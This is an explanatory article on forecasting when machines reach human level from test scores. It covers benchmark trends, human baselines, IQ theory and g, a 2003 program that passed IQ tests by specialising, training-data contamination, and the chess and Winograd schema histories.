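# Using intelligence tests to forecast when machines reach human level, and why specialised machines pass them early

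## How can a test score forecast human-level AI?

Human-level AI means a machine that performs as well as a stated group of people across a stated range of tasks. Many researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for roughly the same thing. One way to forecast when it will arrive is to give machines the kinds of tests that measure ability in people. A forecaster plots the machines' scores over the years, fits a line to them, and extends it to the score that people get. The forecast is the date when the line reaches that score.

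The method has an advantage over guesswork because it starts from measurements. Its main weakness is that a machine can reach the human score on a test without having the ability that score would indicate in a person.

### The three steps

The forecaster first chooses one or more tests. AI researchers compare systems using tests called benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark may sample a single domain, meaning one kind of ability or subject matter, such as arithmetic, vision or long-term memory. A battery is a set of tests that covers several domains, all taken by the same person or system. Either can be used for a forecast if it has a human baseline, which is the score that a described group of people got on the same test under stated conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind plan for comparing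 machines with people, calls for giving both the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. If the people work from memory while the machine searches the web, a comparison of their scores means little.

The next step is to record the best machine score at each date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical study of benchmark scores from 2020 to 2025, calls this running maximum the "frontier envelope". Forecasters prefer it to an average because they want to know what the best machine can do, and the release of a weaker model does not change that. But a running maximum can never fall, so the plot can only show progress or a standstill. A record score may also owe something to luck because, as Burnell and colleagues warn, a system can get quite different results when it repeats the same task.

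The last step is to extend the trend until it reaches the human baseline. A straight line is the simplest choice, though forecasters also fit curves that flatten near the top of the scale.

A benchmark can help forecast human-level AI only over part of its score range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that a bad model and an extremely bad one will both score 0%, so the test cannot tell them apart. A benchmark saturates when leading systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* places this point at 90%. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. This is a problem for forecasting because skilled people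 also tend to score high on tests in their own field, so the human baseline can easily fall in the saturated range.

### What has to be true for the forecast to work

Forecasting human-level AI from test scores assumes that the trend in scores will continue and that a machine that reaches the human score has the ability the test is meant to measure.

A forecast can correctly predict a machine's test score without showing that the machine will have the ability the test is meant to measure. Suppose a physics exam is meant to show whether test-takers can solve unfamiliar problems in mechanics. Educated adults who have studied the subject score 90%. The best machine scores 20% in the first year and 60% four years later, a gain of 10 points a year. If scores keep rising at that rate, the best machine will reach the human baseline in three more years. Suppose it then scores exactly 90%, as the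 forecaster predicted.

But suppose also that the examiners build their questions from a few dozen patterns, and that the machine's developers trained it on thousands of past papers. The machine has learned to recognise each pattern and fill in the numbers, so it fails on a mechanics problem in a form that has never appeared in the examination. A student who scored 90% would usually cope, because they got that score by learning mechanics. The forecaster predicted the machine's score correctly but misjudged its ability. The machine had specialised, which means it passed the test using methods, knowledge or training that do not carry over to other tasks.

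One of the two assumptions is easier to check than the other. If the trend breaks, the next point lands below the line. But if the score no longer reflects the ability, the plot still looks as expected, and nobody will notice until they try the machine on something else.

There is some support for trusting trends. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, cites a large retrospective study of technology forecasts in which extrapolating measured trends typically worked better than expert judgement. But the study was about technologies in general, and Sarma and colleagues note that extrapolation cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau.

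The assumption about ability is the more troublesome one, because the tests were made for people. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, observes that their designers wanted to tell one person from another, and so took for granted that everyone taking the test shares the basic features of human intelligence. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes how a computer without those features could still do well. It could be a bundle of separate programs, one for number sequences, another for patterns in shapes and another for verbal analogies, and might earn a respectable IQ score while being almost useless for anything else.

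A machine's score can rise partly because it has become more able and partly because its developers have fitted it to the test, so a forecast depends on how much of the trend carries over to other tasks. This problem arises in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR. The paper tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR extended the trend to the date when machines would manage tasks that take a person a month, and then checked the trend against somewhat more realistic work. Progress there was not noticeably slower, but METR could not rule out slower progress on the full range of tasks in a software engineer's job.

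### Whose level, and on which tasks

The forecast date depends on which human baseline is used. "Human level" has at least four common meanings, and a forecast that is right for one may be wrong by decades for another.

The least demanding standard for human-level AI is the performance of the median adult. Burnell and colleagues would test a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then report the percentage of the sample that the machine outperforms in each of ten mental faculties. By this measure, a machine above the 50th percentile in all ten has matched the median adult, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten has matched almost anyone in the sample.

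*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares machines with a well-educated adult across ten domains. The standard is the range of abilities that one such person commonly has, not the pooled knowledge of all of them. It leaves out physical skills and the specialised know-how needed for particular jobs, so a machine could pass and still be unable to replace an accountant.

Others use experts as the standard. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a Google DeepMind scheme that ranks a system as "competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th and "exceptional" at the 99th. The scheme compares machines only with people who have the relevant skill, so the median is well above that of the general population. Sarma and colleagues list a stricter version, under which a machine must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually every cognitive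 task.

The fourth meaning is economic. A machine reaches human level when it can do all or most paid work. Muehlhauser shows that this definition leaves many details to be decided. His own version requires a machine to match the median worker in 95% of the occupations that the US government lists, with at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He suggests that someone interested in the job market might prefer 70% of occupations, a year of training, and the same cost as a human worker. Both definitions are reasonable, and a machine could satisfy either one years before the other.

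The date when machines reach human level on a test depends on which humans they are compared with. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects from chemistry to law. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which collected human baselines for a March 2026 analysis, lists 34.5% for crowd workers recruited online and 89.8% for experts, though the expert figure is the test-makers' own estimate. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored about 44% in 2020, which was already above the crowd workers. By 2024 several models had scored over 86%, still just short of the experts. Machines therefore reached human level on MMLU in 2020 or earlier if the standard is crowd workers, and in 2024 or later if it is experts.

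Machines have not passed these lines in the expected order of median adult, educated adult, then expert. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scores above domain experts on a scale that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab built from technical and scientific benchmarks, but it got only 57% on the ten-domain measure of Hendrycks and colleagues, where 100% stands for a well-educated adult. The range of tasks matters here at least as much as the group of people used for comparison. Educated adults know less than experts, but they can remember what happened last week. A science exam doesn't test that kind of memory, so a machine can outscore experts on the exam and still fall short of a definition of human level that includes it.

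A definition with several domains also needs a rule for combining them. If a machine must reach human level in every domain, the date depends on the slowest one, and Muehlhauser points out that the machine will probably be vastly superhuman in many of the others by then. The research project AI Impacts has tried a looser rule, which counts human-level AI as achieved when the median subfield of AI research reaches human level, though half of the subfields could still be below that level on that date.

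Even with the definition fixed, the baseline depends on who sat the test. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions at PhD level. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists two expert baselines for it, 81.2% and 69.7%, from two different groups of specialists. For machines that gain ten points a year, that difference alone moves the forecast by more than a year. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that many baselines come from whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students and collaborators. They propose to use the whole world's population as the reference. If *p* is the share of people who would answer a question correctly, its difficulty is

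L = −log_B(p),

where B is a base that they fit for each ability. With B = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has difficulty 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer has difficulty 2. A machine's level would then correspond to a share of humanity and not to a percentage on some particular test. The weak point is *p*. Nobody has given these questions to a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues have a language model estimate the figure from the results of smaller groups and a description of who was in them.

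### How this differs from other forecasts

Expert surveys ask researchers for a date instead of using a test. The best-known recent one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. The equivalent date for automating every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the question strongly influenced the answers.

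Other forecasts extend the trend in computing power. The forecaster estimates how much computation the human brain performs and when that much will be affordable. Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 model of this type gave a median date of around 2050. But estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, and having enough hardware does not guarantee that anyone knows what software to run on it. Test scores avoid both problems because they record what machines actually do. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025) argues that forecasters should also reason about how difficult the remaining tasks are, using evidence such as the brain's resources and the supply of training data.

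### From Turing's game to the present

Researchers have tied forecasts to tests since the field began. Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. His forecast included a test, a score and a date, but no trend in scores, because no machine had yet played the game. Instead, he gave a figure for computer storage of about 10⁹ binary digits, some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester machine he used as an example.

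Later proposals moved away from conversation, partly because, as Legg and Hutter complain, Turing's imitation game rewards a machine for faking human failings such as slow arithmetic. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) recounts two of them. Ben Goertzel suggested that a robot should enrol at a university and earn a degree. Nils Nilsson had proposed an "employment test" in 2005, which measures progress by the jobs machines can do. Nilsson's test suits forecasting better than Turing's because the share of jobs machines can do can rise year by year, giving forecasters a trend to extend. Around the same time, Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski argued for using the tests psychologists already had, and defined an intelligent agent as one that excels at all of them.

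Large institutions have since taken up test batteries with human baselines. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has developed indicators that compare AI and robots with human skills, and presents them as a way for governments to check what technology leaders say about AGI. In February 2026 four academics at UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that the future Turing envisaged is already here, as Erika Johnson reported for the university. Gary Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had been reached, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker NVIDIA, said it had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man named a definition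 or a test.

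## Why do IQ tests work for people, and what happens when a machine takes one?

An IQ test takes an hour or two and consists of puzzles that few people meet elsewhere, such as finding the next number in a series. The score still roughly predicts how a person will do at school and at work, because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. Testing a few abilities therefore gives information about many. A machine's abilities may not be related in this way. In 2003 an undergraduate and her supervisor presented a small program that scored close to the human average on IQ tests and could do nothing else.

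### Why a short test is informative

An IQ score describes a person's position among other people. Besides its questions, an IQ test therefore needs a database of results from people who took it earlier, which MIT Technology Review's *IQ test result advanced AI machine matches four year old childs score* (2015) describes. The first tests compared a child's mental age with the child's real age, so a 12-year-old who performed like a typical 10-year-old had an IQ of 10/12 × 100, or 83. Modern tests report how far a score lies from the average of the comparison group. The average is set at 100 and a standard deviation is 15 points on most tests, so about 84% of people score below 115.

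In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the British psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) studied how children's results in different subjects were related. Marks in classics and French had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The weakest correlation, between music and telling one pitch from another, was 0.40. All fifteen correlations among his six measures were positive, and psychologists have since found the same pattern in almost every collection of mental tests.

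Spearman explained the pattern with a single general factor, g, which summarises the tendency of scores on different mental tests to rise and fall together. The method he founded, factor analysis, looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could produce the correlations. With one factor, the model is

z_i = λ_i g + s_i,

where z_i is a person's score on test i compared with the average, g is their standing on the general factor, and s_i is whatever is specific to that test. The number λ_i, the test's g loading, is the correlation between the test and g. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. In Spearman's data the loadings for classics and French are 0.958 and 0.882, which gives 0.84, close to the 0.83 that he observed. Six loadings reproduce all fifteen correlations to within 0.06.

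This is why a short test can be informative. Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete patterns of shapes, has a g loading of about 0.8, so about 64% of the variation in its scores (0.8 squared) reflects g. A battery of tests measures g better because adding up the scores partly cancels out the parts of each score that don't reflect g. Total IQ from a long battery can correlate with g at more than 0.95.

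Psychologists disagree about what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, according to Science News' *Essence of g*. His contemporary Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small mental processes and any two tests shared some of them. A short test can make predictions about people on either account because people are built alike, but neither account gives a reason to expect the same correlations in something built differently.

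The predictions are useful but far from exact. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which IQ correlated at 0.43 with skill at complex problem-solving, which means IQ accounts for about 18% (0.43 squared) of the variation in that skill. That would help an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants, but it is a weak guide to how any one of them would perform. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports that adding specific abilities improves the forecast. It also reports wide agreement that human abilities form a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top.

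The usual version of this hierarchy is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which has g at the top, ten broad abilities in the middle, and many narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory span, at the bottom. José Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* lists the broad abilities as fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar material), crystallised intelligence (learned knowledge), quantitative reasoning, reading and writing, short-term memory, long-term storage and retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, processing speed, and reaction or decision speed.

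The middle level is there because some tests correlate more strongly than g alone predicts. When a sample of Scots took the Wechsler adult battery, a widely used IQ test, their scores for copying designs with blocks and for assembling objects correlated at 0.58. The two tests' g loadings predict a correlation of only 0.39. Both tests need visual processing, and a broad visual ability accounts for the rest of the correlation.

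The CHC model describes how people differ from one another, and Hernández-Orallo warns against reading it as a list of the parts any mind must have. The model can group two abilities that depend on quite different mechanisms because people who have one usually have the other. It has nevertheless become a popular starting point for AI test batteries, including the ten-domain measure of Hendrycks and colleagues.

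### When the same score means the same thing

A score has the same meaning in two groups only if the test relates to the ability in the same way in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. In symbols, it requires that

P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ),

where X is the score, θ is the ability and G is the group. Once we know someone's ability, learning which group they belong to should not change the score we expect.

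Suppose native English speakers and people who have just begun learning English take a test of arithmetic word problems in English. A learner who is as good at arithmetic as a native speaker will score lower. The test may still rank the learners reasonably well by arithmetic ability, but a score of 60% doesn't indicate the same ability in both groups.

Measurement invariance can fail even between people of different ages. A test designed for adults reveals little about 4-year-olds, as MIT Technology Review notes, so test-makers write separate questions and collect separate norms for each age group. Hernández-Orallo thinks human tests lack invariance outside the human population, and sometimes outside the adult population.

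Memory for digits shows how badly the inference from a test score to general ability can fail for a computer. In one common subtest, people hear a string of digits and repeat it. A harder version, in which they repeat the digits backwards, has a noticeably higher g loading because they have to hold the digits in mind while rearranging them. An ordinary computer program can store a million digits and reverse them with one instruction. It gets a perfect score because the computer has a memory chip, which is no reason to expect that it can reason.

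A program like this could be one of the separate programs in the bundle that Legg and Hutter described. They note that a person, or even an ape, is obviously not such a bundle, so nobody needs to check for one during an IQ test. Hernández-Orallo adds that one person takes all the tests in a battery, whereas a claim that AI has solved tests A and B usually means that one system solved A and another solved B.

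Test-makers cannot fix the problem by choosing the questions that best reflect g in people. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that machines did well both on arithmetic, which has a fairly low g loading, and on completing series, which has a very high one. People can read distorted letters with hardly any thought, but machines were so bad at it at the time that websites used it to keep them out. A g loading is a correlation across a population, and it is unclear what population a machine belongs to. A programmer can write a machine that fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones. Whether the scores of real AI systems share a general factor is a separate question, which researchers can answer only by measuring them.

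### A program with an average IQ

The clearest demonstration that an IQ score need not mean intelligence is a program written at Monash University in Australia. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes the program, which was about 960 lines of code in the programming language Perl. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later recalled that it was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work.

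Sanghi and Dowe noticed that most IQ tests use the same few types of question. Their program identified a question's type by searching for keywords, then applied a rule for that type. For example, a question containing "next", "number" and "sequence" would go to the rules for number series. They worked out a method for almost every common type but finished only a small part of what they had planned.

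| Type of question | Method | Working in 2003? |
|---|---|---|
| Next number or letter in a series | Compare with known kinds of series | Yes |
| Missing number or letter in the middle | Fill the gap by the same rules, then check the whole series | No |
| Missing beginning or end of a word | Try every possibility in a word list | Mostly |
| Grid of numbers or letters | Look for sums or operations that fit every row | No |
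| Directions | Turn each move into an angle and a distance, then calculate the position | No |
| Comparisons, such as who is tallest | Build a ranking from the statements | No |
| Odd one out | Search lists of words by category | No |
| Letters coded as numbers | Find a formula linking the numbers to the letters' computer codes | No |
| Pictures | No workable method, because the program accepted only text | No |

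Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later gave a slightly different account, in which the program could also handle problems with numbers missing from the middle.

For number series, the program tested whether each number was the previous one plus a fixed amount, the previous one times a fixed amount, or part of some other standard pattern. It could continue 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each number is the sum of the previous two plus 2, so the next is 32. For word puzzles, it used a list of 25,143 words. Asked for two letters that complete "ma", "fa" and "chara", it would try endings until it found "de", which gives "made", "fade" and "charade". When the program could not handle a type of question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/n of a mark, where n is the number of possible answers. This is the average score from guessing.

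They gave it twelve tests, counting a score between 90 and 110 as average intelligence.

| Test | Program's IQ | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 | 100 |
| Eysenck tests 1 to 4 | 107.5, 107.5, 101, 103.25 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck tests 5 to 8 | 107.5, 95, 112.5, 110 | 90–110 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| I.Q. Test from Norway | 60 | 100 |
| Mean of all twelve | 96.27 | 92–108 |

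The mean of 96 overstates how well the program did. Eight of the twelve tests came from one psychologist, Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged about 106 on those. If those eight count as a single test, the mean falls to 83. Someone also had to retype most of the questions into a form the program could read, for instance by changing the word puzzle "wi..nt" to "2-wi-nt".

The range of scores, from 59 to 112.5, is more informative than the mean. Sanghi and Dowe wrote that an intelligent program should not do very well on one IQ test and very badly on another. Theirs did well on tests with a lot of mathematics and pattern-finding and badly on those that relied on language and general knowledge. A person's results on different IQ tests vary too, but a gap of more than 50 points would make a psychologist suspect an error in the testing.

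The experiment still achieved its aim, because answering two types of question, plus credit for guessing, was enough for an average score on most of the tests. Hernández-Orallo (2016) argues in *AI Evaluation* that testing a system built for one task evaluates the researchers who built it more than the system. Here the score mostly reflects how well Sanghi and Dowe understood IQ tests.

### Detterman's challenge

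In February 2011, IBM's computer system Watson beat two former champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* Douglas Detterman, the editor of the psychology journal *Intelligence*, thought a quiz was the wrong way to compare a machine with people. In *A challenge to Watson* (Detterman, 2011), he offered to assemble a new battery of intelligence tests that would give any computer a real IQ score.

The challenge had two levels. At the easier level, programmers could supply data and then add algorithms to organise it. At the harder level, they had to supply every algorithm before the machine received any data, and the machine had to organise the information itself, as people do. Detterman thought that only a machine that passed the harder level could count as truly intelligent, and he doubted that anyone would accept the challenge soon.

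Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that someone had already accepted Detterman's challenge eight years earlier, with a student project. They conceded that the project's Perl program might qualify only for the easier level, but it had passed unseen tests, which was close to what the harder level required. They also agreed that Detterman's colleagues could easily design a battery of tests that the average person would pass and the program would fail.

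They objected that programmers would improve the program, the psychologists would replace the tests it could now pass, and the cycle would repeat every few years. Websites that ask visitors to read distorted letters have the same problem, because they have to make the letters harder to read whenever programs learn to decipher them. A battery of tests chosen this way would separate people from the machines of the day, but it would have no particular connection with intelligence.

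Detterman was right that a broad battery is better evidence than a quiz, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed. His harder level was also a good idea, because programmers who must finish their work before they know what the test contains cannot write rules for its questions. This prevents the most obvious way of specialising, and it is a stricter condition than most AI benchmarks have imposed since.

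But new questions are not enough if they belong to familiar types. The Perl program had never seen the particular series in Eysenck's tests and did not need to, because it had general rules for series. Detterman's battery would have had to include types of question that programmers could not anticipate. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were also right that an IQ of 100 would show only that a machine got as many answers right as the average person, not which of the average person's other abilities it had.

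They wanted tests whose difficulty was based on mathematics rather than human performance. Hernández-Orallo had already built one in the 1990s, using series ranked by the length of the shortest program that could generate them. The Perl program scored slightly better than people on that test as well.

### Machine IQs over time

Computer programs have taken intelligence tests since the early 1960s. In 1963 Thomas Evans wrote one for analogies between geometric shapes, and Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky wrote one for letter series. They wanted to understand how people solve such problems, and had no interest in giving the programs an IQ. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, reviewed about thirty such programs, half of them published since 2011. Very few could take more than one kind of test, and many had part of the solution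 written into them.

The review therefore recommends testing AI on many different kinds of problem. If there are only a few kinds, a programmer can combine several specialised programs using what the reviewers call a "big switch", a small piece of code that recognises the type of question and passes it to the right program. Sanghi and Dowe's keyword search was one such switch. Hernández-Orallo reports that each time researchers make a type of IQ problem available, the next system needs less time to master it, though more computing power. The date when machines reach the human score on such a test therefore depends partly on when somebody decides to work on it.

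The published scores do not form a trend. Sanghi and Dowe's program scored 96 in 2003. The next to attract attention, in about 2012, was a program for number series and shape patterns written by Claes Strannegård in Gothenburg. Gizmag reported that earlier programs of this kind generally scored below 100. According to The Aperiodical, the Gothenburg researchers believed theirs could score at least 150. On the usual scale, that would put it above 999 people in a thousand. Three years later, MIT Technology Review reported that an advanced AI system had matched a 4-year-old.

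Each of those results came from a different machine taking a different test, and programs got higher IQs on tests that suited them better. A forecaster who plotted the results would wrongly conclude that machine intelligence had peaked in 2012 and then collapsed.

Liu and Shi (2015), in *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*, tried to fix this by giving people and machines the same test and proposing to repeat it regularly. Its fifteen parts covered taking in information, mastering knowledge, producing new ideas and expressing answers. Twenty psychologists set the weight of each part. In 2014 Liu and Shi tested 50 search engines and 150 people, 50 in each of three age groups. The 18-year-olds scored 97, the 12-year-olds 84.5 and the 6-year-olds 55.5. Google scored highest among the search engines, with 26.5, followed by two Chinese engines,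 Baidu and SO, with 23.5 each.

All 50 search engines scored zero on eight of the fifteen parts, including telling a story from a few given words, picking the odd one out and working out a rule from examples. Those eight parts carried 72% of the weight. With equal weights for all fifteen parts, Google would have scored 45 and the 6-year-olds 63, so the choice of weights accounts for more than a third of the original gap. The scoring also favoured people, since a search engine's answer counted only if it appeared in the first result.

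Repeating the test would have produced a series of scores over time, but the scale stops at 100 and 18-year-olds already scored 97, so a machine could never have scored much higher than an ordinary young adult. Liu and Shi concluded that machine intelligence was developing quickly in arithmetic and general knowledge and slowly in creating new knowledge. But their results came from a single year, so they could show where machines were weak, not how fast machines were improving.

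### Language models and published questions

Legg and Hutter's bundle of separate programs is a poor description of language models. Nobody writes rules for number series into them, and the same model can tell a story, pick the odd one out and translate a question into French. The main doubt now is about what was in the model's training data.

Chen accepts that newer AI systems tend to get higher IQ scores, but they may also have trained on more material that resembles the tests. Researchers call it contamination when a system's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. In Chen's example, a system trained on material related to an IQ test could score higher than one that wasn't, even if the second system were better at everything else. Training sets are now so large that it is very hard to find out whether a system has trained on such material.

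One way to check whether a model has gained from having seen a test's questions is to use a held-out test, whose questions neither the developers nor the model have had access to. A tester could give the model a published IQ test and an offline one with new questions that people find equally hard. If the model scored 130 on the published test and 110 on the offline one, the 20-point difference would be a rough estimate of that gain.

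A small difference between scores on published and offline questions would be evidence against contamination, but it would not rule out specialisation. Sanghi and Dowe's program would have done equally well on both, as long as the questions were of types it could handle. A language model trained on a million shape puzzles might do the same. To check, a tester needs types of question that were not in the model's training, and these are much harder to produce than new examples of an old type.

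Rewording the questions is an easier check. Hernández-Orallo wrote that an earlier generation of language models could answer more questions than the average person, but made mistakes when the questions were changed slightly. He concluded that comparisons with human scores greatly overestimated those models.

Even a clean score is hard to place on a trend line. Test-makers space IQ points by how human scores are spread, and Chen notes that a machine's rise from 50 to 55 might be a major improvement that looks trivial on the human scale. Some researchers have proposed IQ tests for AI, with norms taken from AI systems. A score of 120 would then mean that a system did better than most other AI systems. That might help a buyer choose between them, but it would be useless for forecasting human-level AI because it wouldn't compare the system with people.

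### Coaching in people

People can also raise their scores by preparing, for example by practising number series until they learn to look at the differences between neighbouring numbers. In the equation for g, practice mainly raises s, the part specific to the test, and raises g much less. A coached person therefore improves most on the kinds of question they practised and only a little on unfamiliar ones. Coaching causes a mild failure of measurement invariance, since two people with the same ability get different scores if only one was coached.

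Coaching adds some points to a person's test score, but that score already reflected abilities such as following instructions, talking about the test afterwards and learning a new card game. Sanghi and Dowe's program got its whole score from the equivalent of coaching.

The average score of a whole population can also rise faster than its ability. James Flynn found that IQ scores had risen for decades, by 5 to 25 points per generation according to Chen's figures. Many researchers do not believe that intelligence rose nearly as much. Test-makers have to keep updating their norms to hold the average at 100, so a machine that gives the same answers can get a lower IQ on this decade's norms than on last decade's.

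## Which tests have machines passed by specialising?

Psychologists designed IQ tests for people, so it is not very surprising that a small program could exploit them. AI researchers have also chosen tests specifically for machines, expecting any machine that passed to have abilities well beyond the test. Machines have passed three of the best known: chess in 1997, the Winograd Schema Challenge (a set of pronoun puzzles) in 2019, and the Turing test in 2025. Each time, the machine lacked much of the ability that researchers had expected.

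### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. They were working at RAND on a chess program that, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, was the first designed to imitate how grandmasters play.

Their belief was reasonable at the time. The mathematician Claude Shannon had calculated that a program would have to examine about 10¹²⁰ games to play perfectly, more than the number of atoms in the universe. Computers were far too slow to play well by trying every possibility, as the Computer History Museum explains, so Newell and Simon proposed giving them heuristics, the rules of thumb people often use to solve problems. If a machine could play well only by working out which moves to consider, as people do, the same skill might help it with many other problems.

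John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, was more cautious. Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes him on the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod, who called chess the fruit fly of AI, after the flies geneticists use to study inheritance. McCarthy added that chess requires some intellectual mechanisms but not others.

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version by 4 to 2 the year before. Deep Blue won mainly by searching through possible moves very quickly, a method that had looked hopeless in the 1950s.

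The program searches by listing its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each one, then its own replies to those, and so on down to some depth. It scores each final position, for example by counting the pieces and checking how safe the king is. Then it works backwards, picking the move that leads to the highest score at each of its own turns and assuming the opponent will pick the move that leads to the lowest. If a move wins a pawn but lets the opponent take a queen, the program counts it as losing a queen. This method is called minimax, and Shannon was among the first to use it for chess.

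Searching ahead in chess is difficult because the number of positions grows so quickly. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead for each side produces 35⁸ positions, or about 2 trillion. Deep Blue had 480 purpose-built chess chips and could examine up to 200 million positions a second, so this search would have taken it about three hours. But a program can skip any line of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. At best, this reduces the search to about 2 × 35⁴ positions, or 3 million, which Deep Blue could examine in a fraction of a second. It had a few minutes for each move, so it could look much further than four moves ahead.

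Deep Blue could only play chess. It could not play draughts or discuss a game it had just won, and an IBM engineer had to move the pieces for it. To win the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011, IBM had to build a different machine, Watson.

Chess is still one of the best examples of a trend that forecast an event. Chess players have Elo ratings, which they earn by playing one another, and machines can earn them in the same way. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the score that A should expect is

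E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player with a 200-point lead should therefore score about 0.76 per game. Ratings have no maximum, so unlike a benchmark they do not saturate when machines become very good.

Machines' chess ratings rose fairly steadily. MIT's program Mac Hack had a rating of about 1,500 in 1967, and Bell Labs' machine Belle reached about 2,250 in 1983. A line through those two ratings rises by 47 points a year and reaches 2,800, roughly Kasparov's 1997 rating, in about 1995. Two ratings make a crude trend, but people at the time drew better ones. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) reproduces a graph by Stephen Coles, apparently from before 1993, that extended the ratings into the future and turned out approximately correct.

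Hardware partly explains why the trend was so regular. Grace reports that chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points each time their computing power doubles. If computing power doubles every two years, that alone adds 15 to 30 points a year, and better programs and special chips can account for the rest of the gain.

In 1958, when no program had a tournament rating, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to a quotation on AGIRecord, a website that collects old predictions. In 1968 the best programs were still well below master level, and the forecast turned out to be 29 years too early. Forecasting from ratings worked much better than forecasting from expert opinion.

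A forecaster who tracked only chess, and who accepted Newell, Shaw and Simon's view that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect, would have expected this to happen in the mid-1990s. The trend in programs' ratings gave a good estimate of when a machine would beat Kasparov, but no information about other abilities. The date of human-level chess also depends on which humans are used for comparison. Programs took about four decades to get from beginner level to beating Kasparov in 1997, but they passed the median adult long before then, because most adults play chess badly or not at all.

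Adding other games would not have helped much either. Grace notes that backgammon and poker programs also improved gradually, with backgammon taking about two decades, but that programs for chess, go, poker and backgammon all used different algorithms. A forecaster who averaged their scores would still have been measuring specialised programs.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) points out that most people play chess badly and are no less intelligent for it. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test based on working out what a pronoun refers to, which nearly everybody does well.

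Levesque's best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The reader has to say what is too large. The answer is the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", the answer is the suitcase. He named such pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contained a similar pair about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit.

The two sentences differ by only a word or two, so grammar does not reveal the answer. A person seems to work it out from knowing how objects fit into containers. Other schemas seem to require knowledge of what blocks a view, or how someone should feel towards a friend who paid for their education. Levesque expected a machine to need this common sense too. He argued that the test would be easier to mark than the Turing test and harder to cheat.

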